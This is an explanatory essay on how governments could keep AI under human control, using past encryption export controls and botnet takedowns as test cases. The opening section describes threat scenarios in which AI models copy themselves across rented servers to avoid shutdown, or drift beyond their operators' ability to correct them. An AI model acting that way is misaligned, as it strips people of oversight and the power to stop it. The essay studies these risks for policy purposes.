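# Can governments keep AI under human control? Coordination, political support and state capacity

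## What governments would have to do to keep AI under human control

Keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under human control means that, for every AI system in operation, some person or organisation can reliably stop or correct it. The worry that this might fail is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. The report describes loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring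 will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Governments have to decide what to prepare for despite this disagreement.

### Two tasks

One task is to limit the growth of uncontrolled AI, meaning running AI systems that nobody can reliably stop or correct. Suppose a criminal group downloads a model, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it rent servers to run copies of itself. Police arrest the group, but the copies keep paying for their servers, and nobody has a list of the servers. The government then has to find the copies and persuade several other countries to shut down the ones on their soil, faster than new copies appear. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that future systems might copy themselves across the world's servers to avoid human intervention, much as computer worms (programs that spread from machine to machine) already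 do.

The other task is to prevent drift out of control, in which an operator loses the ability to stop or correct an AI system. Drift can be sudden, as when a system breaks out of a laboratory's test environment, or it can take years. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance its grid, and at first engineers check every decision. But the system is fast and usually right, rival companies have stopped checking theirs, and the engineers retire. Ten years later the off-switch still works, but using it would black out a region, and nobody on the staff could run the grid by hand. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues also describes this route. Companies, governments and armies may have to cut back on expensive human checking or lose out to competitors who have done so, and an AI system can then gain influence without plotting to obtain it.

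The difference matters for policy because a drifting system still has an operator, whom a government can inspect, license or order to stop. An uncontrolled system has no operator, so officials have to deal with the machines themselves or the companies that own them.

### Why training is easier to control than running a model

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. In training, computers produce the weights by processing enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both require computing power, or compute, which people in the field count in specialised chips or arithmetic operations.

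Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes a great deal of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The amount of compute a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers achieved this growth mainly by buying more chips.

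Running a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and can then run on a single cluster of only a few. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.) Sastry and colleagues put the number for one copy at perhaps a few dozen. Even on that higher figure, training takes several hundred times as many chips as running a copy.

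Large clusters of AI chips are easier for inspectors to find than small ones because they need much more electricity and space. An eight-chip server fits in a cupboard and, by the figures Sastry and colleagues use for a common type, draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Ten thousand of the same chips draw about 13 megawatts, not counting cooling, and need an industrial building, a large grid connection and permits. An official can find the building in utility records or on a satellite image.

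The weights are even easier to hide. The leading open-weight models are about one terabyte each, according to Barnett, and fit on a portable drive from an electronics shop. A hacker or a disloyal employee can also copy a secret model. Even if a government ordered a company to destroy a dangerous model and the company fully complied, a rival government would have no good way to confirm that no copy survived. Barnett concludes that a successful policy would most likely have to prevent the training of such models. Once one exists, states would have to watch every small cluster capable of running it.

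This contrast needs some qualification. A few chips are enough to run one copy of a model, but serving millions of customers takes thousands, and inference as a whole can use more energy than training. Google attributed 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference. An uncontrolled system running on a few chips would be hard to find, but its hardware would also limit how much it could do at once. The line between training and inference is also less sharp than it was. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses techniques that reach frontier abilities by using more compute at inference, without more training compute. And a model good enough to do AI research could, as Barnett points out, speed up progress through inference alone.

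### Coordination, political support and state capacity

Coordination means that everyone whose refusal would defeat a measure acts on it together. Within one country, that may involve a handful of companies and two or three ministries. Across borders, it involves other states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025, by researchers at MIRI who favour a global halt. But whatever the exact numbers, any lead that a pausing country has will run out. Rivals also tend not to trust each other's promises, so agreements between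 them need verification, a way for each state to check that the others are complying.

Political support is the willingness of leaders, legislators, voters and affected firms to accept the burdens of a measure, and to keep accepting them. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist, and it may become harder to find. Barnett lists the growing influence of AI companies and society's growing dependence on AI among the ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. He thinks the companies' influence is reversible but society's dependence is difficult to reverse. Slow drift consists of this same growing dependence. For example, the electricity company's customers would be the first to object if a regulator switched the system off.

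A measure can have all the support it needs and still fail if the government lacks state capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal powers, technical skill and information to carry out a decision. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues judged that national AI institutions would need far more funding and talent than almost any current plan gave them. They also doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to test frontier models. They proposed placing the burden of proof on developers, who would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. This would save the state some work, but it would still need people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

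Some measures are also much more intrusive than others, meaning that government action reaches further into private computers, laboratories, research or trade. Requiring a company to report the size of its data centres is fairly mild. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the most capable future systems and to halt their development, and they want outside auditors on site from the start of a project. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips and ban some research. Remotely deleting a program from citizens' computers without asking them would be among the most intrusive measures.

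Sastry and colleagues support control over compute, but they warn that it could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and put too much power in too few hands. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, which is a sensible protection for ordinary users but also exempts many of the machines on which a stray copy of a model could run. Another reason governments would rather act early is that control at the training stage burdens a small number of very large firms, whereas control at the inference stage could burden anyone with good hardware.

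### The argument from past software

Governments have tried to control harmful software for decades. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that laws against hacking, computer viruses and even spam have performed so poorly that relying on similar laws for AI seems unreasonable. He makes this argument in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, in reply to the claim that government regulation will prevent the problems. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) repeat the point in a much longer survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, and add that regulation moves slowly and goes out of date quickly. They also note that rules may be too weak or too strong because the risk is hard to assess, and that developers who resent the rules may find ways to be less observable.

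Laws can also backfire. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that critics blame two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, for making some systems less secure by creating legal risks for security researchers.

This inference is rather hasty, because neither survey measures how the laws performed or says what would have counted as success. The standard for success may differ between spam and AI. A law that removed 99 per cent of spam would be a great success, but removing 99 per cent of the copies of a dangerous self-copying program might achieve nothing lasting, because the remaining copies could multiply. Laws against spam could therefore have worked better than Yampolskiy implies, and the conclusion about AI could still be right. However, laws against hacking mostly punish people after the offence, whereas many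 proposals for AI would control what developers need before any harm occurs. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy themselves accept that self-policing combined with regulation may work well when there is a compelling reason, such as a threat to human existence.

The main reply is that developing a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, whereas writing a computer virus takes only a laptop and some skill. Sastry and colleagues argue that several properties of chips make them governable. Large clusters are detectable because of their size and power consumption. A chip's owner can exclude others from using it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time, as they can with a file. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. A very small number of companies dominate the key steps of chip production, and only tens of organisations develop AI at the frontier,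 so a government that wants to influence frontier training knows roughly whom to contact.

The reply is strong for training but much weaker for trained models. Sastry and colleagues themselves rate trained models low on detectability, and they cite the American government's failure in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, as a sign of how hard it is to govern an idea once people have it. Control over training may also weaken, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, by a factor of 3 to 60 according to the estimates Barnett collects.

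Both claims are testable. If Yampolskiy is right, past measures against encryption software, computer worms and Tornado Cash (a program that conceals where cryptocurrency payments come from) should have failed for reasons that also apply to AI, such as free copying or the lack of anyone to hold responsible. If Sastry and colleagues are right, measures aimed at chips and at named AI companies should work better than measures aimed at files. Neither argument is much help with slow drift, in which the weights stay with the developer and nobody breaks a law. Evidence on that has to come from attempts to supervise AI developers directly.

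Five questions make such different cases comparable:

- What did the government have to control, and how many people or organisations held it? Ten firms with data centres and a million owners of infected home computers call for different methods.
- Who had to agree? Sometimes one minister's signature is enough, and sometimes a single foreign government can undo the whole measure by staying out.
- Who backed the measure and who opposed it? The answer includes companies and courts as well as voters, and opponents may matter more after the decision than before it.
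- What was the state able to do? This concerns the powers, skills and information it had at the time, and whether it had to borrow them from private firms.
- How long did the result last? Police may clear a worm from thousands of machines in a week, but if its authors can release a new version the next month, the state has bought a few weeks and will need the same powers, allies and money again.

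## Export controls on encryption and hacking software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious research on it. In the United States, this was the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects official American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Universities and software companies then began working on encryption too, and from 1977 until 2000 the American government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading. It relied mainly on export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. Anyone can copy an encryption program almost for free, as with model weights, so the episode is a fair test of Yampolskiy's claim about past software.

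### The NSA and the universities

In 1975 and 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman conceived public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that other people are tapping. In *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, van Oorschot judges that it set the world on a new course. Diffie and Hellman published the idea openly, and the NSA had no say in the decision.

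Hellman's group at Stanford planned to speak at a conference run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the institute to warn that such talks could violate export law. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the warning as unofficial. Hellman consulted the university's lawyers, and the talks went ahead. He delivered his students' papers himself because the lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but lifted it within months after protests.

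The two sides then settled on a milder, voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, which included an NSA representative, proposed that researchers send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes and the researchers could refuse. Some researchers did submit papers. The arrangement needed no new law and cost almost nothing, but it depended entirely on goodwill, and it did not cover companies that wanted to sell encryption or researchers in other countries.

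### The 40-bit limit

The government had a stronger power over companies. Encryption was on the Munitions List, a list of military goods that nobody could export without a State Department licence. Americans could buy and use any encryption at home, but in the 1990s exported products were in practice limited to keys of 40 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). Longer keys put a product on the list, as the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains.

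The simplest attack on an encrypted message is to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as a 40-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, and assuming keys of every length take equally long to test, the work compares as follows.

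| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 million billion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. The Foundation was luckier in its public demonstration and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after about a quarter of the search. A machine a billion times faster would still need 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

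These numbers made the policy very hard to sustain. Officials wanted encryption that was strong enough for business but weak enough for the NSA to read. Such a level may have existed while only a rich government could afford to break 56 bits, but computers kept getting cheaper, and soon a charity could do it too. In 1995, a French researcher used idle office computers to break a 40-bit session of the Netscape web browser in eight days. Moving to 128 bits cost a software company next to nothing, and then nobody, including the NSA, could break the message this way.

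### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people 128-bit encryption for their email. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without charging him or giving a reason. The investigation had made him famous but had not retrieved the copies abroad. MIT Press had also published the full source code (the program as its author writes it) as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

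The Clinton administration tried a different approach in April 1993. It offered industry a telephone chip called Clipper, with a strong secret cipher designed by the NSA and a built-in way for the police to listen. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, locked with the chip's own key. An officer with legal authority could obtain both halves, unlock the block and decode the call. The receiving chip checked the block and would not work without a valid one.

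Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the weak point in 1994. The check relied on a 16-bit checksum, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could generate blocks until one passed, which took around 42 minutes on the card Blaze tested. That was slow for a phone call but practical for email. The user could then encrypt messages with the NSA's cipher, and the block the police received would be meaningless.

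The flaw embarrassed the government, but Clipper had little support anyway. In a Time/CNN poll of March 1994, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters described it. Adoption was voluntary, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. Officials kept pursuing government access, but began using export permission as the incentive. When they moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996, they let companies export 56-bit products if the companies submitted plans for products with recoverable keys. The concession was temporary, and within two years the administration had dropped the condition.

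### Code as speech

The licensing rules were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code. The State Department told him in 1992 that he would need a licence, and he sued in 1995. His lawyers argued that source code is speech because programmers read it to learn from it, and that requiring official permission before speaking violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution. A federal district judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals court panel upheld the judgment two to one. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

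Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him in 1998 because such code mainly performs a function and only occasionally expresses ideas. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed this ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has a good enough reason, and sent the case back to the lower court.

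These rulings are narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Neither case reached the Supreme Court, and the court that issued the broader ruling later withdrew it. Neither court had to consider anything like model weights, which no programmer reads to learn from. Still, officials faced a real chance of losing the whole licensing system.

### Why the controls gave way

By then the main economic argument for the controls had also failed. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms that American companies could not freely export. A bank in Frankfurt that wanted 128-bit encryption could therefore buy it from a German or British firm, and the American rule cost an American company the sale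 without keeping the encryption from the bank.

Software companies, which had money and allies in Congress, worked to loosen the controls alongside civil liberties groups with whom they otherwise had little in common. Police and intelligence agencies opposed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that bills to loosen the controls got through committees in both chambers in 1999 but went no further. The administration acted before Congress did, announcing a new policy in September 1999 and issuing the rules on 14 January 2000.

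Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers. Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) reports that industry saw the change as a victory. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still reviewed products before sale, received reports afterwards and could refuse licences for strong encryption bound for foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern". The state had stopped trying to control who had encryption and settled for knowing what was on the market. The terrorist attacks of 2001 did not reverse this policy, as Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

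The US government failed to stop the spread of encryption even though the NSA probably knew more about codes than any other organisation in the world. That expertise did not help it stop downloads, and the government also needed the agreement of dozens of other countries, which it never fully had.

### Delay, and what it cost

The controls probably had some success from the NSA's point of view, because an agency that intercepts communications in bulk cares much more about what ordinary people use by default than about a determined minority with PGP. Many companies preferred to sell one version of a product worldwide, so the export limit also weakened the encryption Americans got. Netscape made a version of its browser with strong encryption for Americans, but getting it took extra steps, and many Americans used the weak version. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty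 1999* (1999), a survey by opponents of the controls, called them the most powerful obstacle to encryption's development and spread.

It is hard to say how long export controls delayed the spread of encryption. American export law did not stop websites from encrypting their traffic after January 2000, yet Firefox users only began loading half of their pages over encrypted connections around the start of 2017. Cost, inconvenience and indifference evidently held encryption back too. I think the controls delayed it by a few years in commercial products and hardly at all for people who really wanted secrecy.

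For AI, that kind of success is worth less, since slowing down the average user would not stop the few copies that get away.

The controls were also still making websites less secure in 2015. To satisfy the export rules, engineers in the 1990s had built deliberately weak "export-grade" modes into the software that secures web connections. After 2000 nobody needed these modes, but many servers still accepted them. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept traffic between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the website offered an export-grade key of 512 bits, which many browsers wrongly accepted. (These are RSA keys, which must be much longer than the keys in the table because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key.) Factoring one took about seven hours and $100 of rented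 computing. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

Logjam followed in May 2015. It used the same trick against a different way of agreeing on keys, called Diffie-Hellman, and worked on about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. By then anyone could be the attacker, and the victims included the Americans whom the policy was meant to protect. A weakness that a government requires in widely used software may remain after the government repeals the requirement.

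### The Wassenaar Arrangement and intrusion software

The US government had recognized early on that export controls by one country would mostly shift sales to sellers in other countries. Countries now agree on common rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has operated since 1996 and succeeded the committee through which Western countries had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. India's entry in December 2017 brought the membership to 42 states, including the United States, Russia, Japan and nearly all of the European Union. China and Israel are not members.

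The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain two lists, one of weapons and one of "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses. They change the lists by consensus, so any member can block a new entry. The arrangement is not a treaty and has no penalties. Each government writes the lists into its own law, decides on its own licences, and may approve a sale that another member has refused. In December 1998 the members kept encryption on the dual-use list but moved it to a less strict part.

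In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their export control list. The British government had proposed the control after reporters and researchers found European spyware on the devices of dissidents, including Bahraini activists. It defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and then either to take data or to make a program run someone else's instructions. The members listed the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, which includes technical knowledge. They left the software itself off the list because otherwise anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border would have been exporting a controlled item.

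Security researchers objected mainly to this last part. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher usually writes an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to take control. An exploit can easily fit the definition, and an explanation of how to build one can count as technology for developing it. Under a strict reading, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product would need a licence from the US government before sending the company the details. She might wait weeks for it while criminals used the same flaw.

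The US Commerce Department published a strict draft rule in May 2015. It received more than 260 comments, almost all of them hostile. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its own security staff work in many countries. The department withdrew the draft, and in 2016 the American government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate a text it had already accepted. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (telling those responsible about a flaw so that they can fix it) or for responding to a cyber incident. The United States put the control into force in March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to it.

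This was a better result than the 40-bit limit in that the final text targeted a small number of commercial suppliers and left researchers mostly alone. But its reach was limited. Exports by NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, depended on licences from Israel's defence ministry. The long delay is also a warning. Officials and diplomats had written a definition that sounded reasonable to them but covered the daily work of people who fix security holes, and they had apparently involved too few of those people. An export rule on "dangerous AI research" could have the same flaw, because people who test models for dangerous abilities have to produce some of the dangerous material themselves.

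### The NSA's request in 2026

In 2026 the NSA was again asking researchers to hold back work on encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December. According to a summary of its account in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted the two companies to stop, and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA. All of these reports rely on unnamed sources.

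On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said publicly that the companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

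On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that each company had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and tightened security, and that they would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause, but wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP took this as apparent confirmation that their tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused.

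For that argument the companies cited an article from the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with security agencies and careful handling of any discovery that threatens systems in use. She objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and mathematical discoveries do not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

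Her distinction between delaying disclosure and delaying discovery is sensible, but it does not fully answer the NSA's worry. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work. A secret finding can leak, and an attack that fits in a few pages of mathematics is even easier to steal than a file of weights. Delaying discovery would prevent theft of the result in the meantime, but defenders who stop looking will not learn which systems to replace first.

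The value of a pause then depends on how far behind the rivals are and what the defenders do during it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, so even the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues guessed could matter. Six months would not be enough for the rest of the internet, where replacing the old methods will take years.

This resembles 1977 in that the agency is the same, the public accounts describe a request rather than a legal order, and the researchers reply that knowledge crosses borders. Something like the voluntary review of 1981 has also returned. Anthropic showed drafts of separate papers on post-quantum methods to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them on 30 November, according to a statement reproduced in the thezvi newsletter's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. One critic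 there blames the weeks of secrecy for needless panic.

But in the 1990s the government wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption and industry fought it, whereas now it wants everyone to adopt stronger encryption quickly and industry agrees. It also has far fewer people to persuade. Hellman needed only a pencil and a few students, and Zimmermann a home computer, but the 2026 findings came from unreleased models held by a handful of companies, and going further may take a great deal of compute. This fits Sastry and colleagues' view that governments can influence AI while it still depends on scarce chips. None of this suggests that anyone could contain the findings once they became public.

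The secrecy is also new. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as something like a secret regulatory regime, under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. This may work well while a few companies and one capable agency want roughly the same thing, but an outsider who thinks the NSA has asked for too much or too little has no published decision to challenge. Bernstein could sue the State Department because it had told him in writing that he needed a licence.

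## Removing worms and botnets from private computers

The controls on encryption failed partly because so many people wanted encryption. Hardly anyone wants malicious software on their computer, so governments that remove it should at least find it easier to win support. Worms often spread without anyone opening a file, and they can add the computers they infect to a botnet, a set of computers that a distant operator controls without their owners noticing. Criminals use botnets to steal passwords, knock websites offline or install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

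An infected machine is useful to its operator only if the two can communicate. Usually the program contains some internet addresses and contacts them every few hours to ask for instructions. The authorities can attack this arrangement in three ways:

- They can seize the command servers, the computers that give the instructions. Police can do this in a morning if the servers are in a friendly country, but the operators can rent new ones elsewhere.
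- They can take the domain names that infected machines call. The registry, which is the organisation that runs an ending such as .com or .de, blocks the name or points it at a researchers' computer called a sinkhole. The machines then report to the sinkhole, and the researchers can estimate how many there are and where.
- They can delete the program from the victims' machines, usually by sending a command through the botnet itself. Only this method removes the infection, but it also means that the state alters a computer whose owner has done nothing wrong.

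### Conficker

Microsoft issued a fix for a serious flaw in Windows on 23 October 2008. Four weeks later, somebody released Conficker, a worm that used the flaw to spread. One security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that nearly everyone involved estimated that the worm infected more than five million machines at its peak.

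Every day the worm calculated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. Its author had the same formula and needed to register only one name to reach the machines, whereas defenders had to block all 250 every day. Researchers soon worked out the formula and could produce the lists in advance. But they could not make the worm delete itself, because it accepted only code that carried the author's digital signature.

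At first a small company called Support Intelligence registered names at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes what followed from the viewpoint of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. In early February 2009 ICANN staff met the FBI, Microsoft, several researchers and the three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. The companies agreed to block the names, and ICANN waived its fees. The Chinese registry also joined, more readily than the group had expected. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that the registry took over names that already had owners without checking them. The alliance, which became the Conficker Working Group, announced itself on 12 February, when it had already registered every name for the next ten days.

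The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version, which researchers found in late February. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them national. Each machine would try only 500 of the names, so one unblocked name would let the author reach about 1 per cent of the machines that day, but one every day would let him reach about 63 per cent within 100 days. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate. Some wanted a court order, which was awkward because the list changed daily. A few replied that their national law forbade what the group was asking, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the great majority cooperated.

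Even so, nearly a million machines received the new version, some of them because the group had overlooked two domain names in March. Those machines could also pass updates directly to each other, without using a domain name. In April the author used them to install a fake antivirus program.

Governments played a small part in this. Police from several countries followed the group's mailing lists, but the Rendon Group found them "unable or unwilling to formally contribute". Many of the people doing the work were volunteers working at night and at weekends. They had no legal power over foreign registries and relied on goodwill, which Piscitello doubts would be enough for several such emergencies at once.

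The Conficker Working Group considered its greatest success to be keeping the worm's author from controlling most of the infected machines, and its greatest failure to be not getting those machines cleaned up. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used sinkhole records from 62 countries to measure the cleanup. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet long before. In the median country, the number of infections fell by 37 per cent a year, halving about every 18 months. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on.

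Several governments had meanwhile supported national centres that told internet providers which customers had infections and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues found that the leading centres had no visible effect on the cleanup. Some providers may have ignored a worm that no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers reported that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Software piracy mattered much more. Other things being equal, infections peaked at a level 5.5 times higher in countries with a lot of unlicensed software than in countries with little, probably because people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. Governments might have reduced infections more by making sure that everyone got updates.

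### Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. Its operators infected computers through email attachments and later sold other criminals access to them. American prosecutors counted about 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021.

In the last week of January 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States and Ukraine jointly took over Emotet's servers. They had to take over all the servers at once, because any they missed could have sent the infected computers new server addresses. Ukrainian police also arrested two people.

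The German federal police then prepared a file that infected machines downloaded through Emotet's own update system. From then on, the machines contacted only police servers. On 25 April the file removed Emotet. The delay gave investigators time to collect evidence and owners time to look for other malware that Emotet had brought in, which the file did not remove. The file reached machines in many countries, including the United States, without their owners' consent.

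In mid-November 2021, researchers noticed that computers infected with another botnet, Trickbot, were downloading a new version of Emotet. Emotet's operators had built new servers and used another gang's victims to restart it. By January 2022, the security company Check Point ranked Emotet as the most widespread malware in the world. Still, the operation had kept Emotet offline for almost ten months, during which criminals had to get into victims' computers some other way.

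### How American courts came to authorise remote deletion

In 2011 the FBI asked owners for written consent before it deleted a botnet program called Coreflood from their machines. The process was slow, and few owners answered. The FBI would have needed a warrant to delete the program without consent, and under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure a judge could generally issue one only for property in his or her own district. A botnet with victims in all 94 federal districts might have required a separate warrant for each.

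An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2016 removed this obstacle. One judge may now authorise remote access to computers in any number of districts if criminals have damaged machines in at least five of them, or if somebody has used technology to conceal where a computer is. Senator Ron Wyden and several colleagues tried to stop the change, but Congress did not block it before the deadline. The amendment refers to searching computers and to seizing or copying information. Prosecutors treat deleting a malicious program as seizing it, and judges have accepted this.

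In April 2021, the FBI used the power on Microsoft Exchange servers, which handle email for businesses. Hackers had broken into many thousands of them and left web shells, small scripts that let them return and give commands. Hundreds of owners had not removed theirs. With a warrant from a court in Texas, the FBI connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence and told the server to delete it. The FBI did not look for other malware or repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. The court allowed the FBI to tell the owners afterwards, by email or through their internet providers.

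In August 2023 the FBI acted against Qakbot, a program that ransomware gangs used to enter victims' networks. According to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Hacks QakBot, Quietly Removes Botnet Infections* (2023), investigators got into the operators' control panel, found that it had infected more than 700,000 machines, and sent the infected machines a command to uninstall it. This removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of computers.

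The PlugX operation, which the Justice Department announced in January 2025, removed a spying program from 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. American prosecutors said that the Chinese government had paid hackers to develop this version of PlugX. The program already contained a command to delete itself. The French security company Sekoia had paid seven dollars to take control of the internet address that the program contacted, and worked with French police on a way to send the command. The FBI tested the method and used it under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and early January 2025. Internet providers passed on notice of the operation to the computers' owners.

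The FBI went further in April 2026 with Operation Masquerade than it had in 2021, when it left the Exchange flaw open for the owners to fix. Russian military intelligence had hijacked thousands of home and office routers and used some of them to steal passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* explains that the FBI sent the American routers commands that collected evidence, restored the proper settings and blocked the hackers' way in. Owners could undo the changes with a factory reset, but iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* points out that they did not know about the changes beforehand.

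Critics such as Wyden and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that a single judge can let the police into thousands of computers whose owners are not suspected of any crime. The judge may be unable to tell whether the code is safe, and a mistake could disable a machine that a hospital depends on. Owners learn of the warrant too late to contest it, if at all, and an unexpected email from the FBI looks a lot like a scam.

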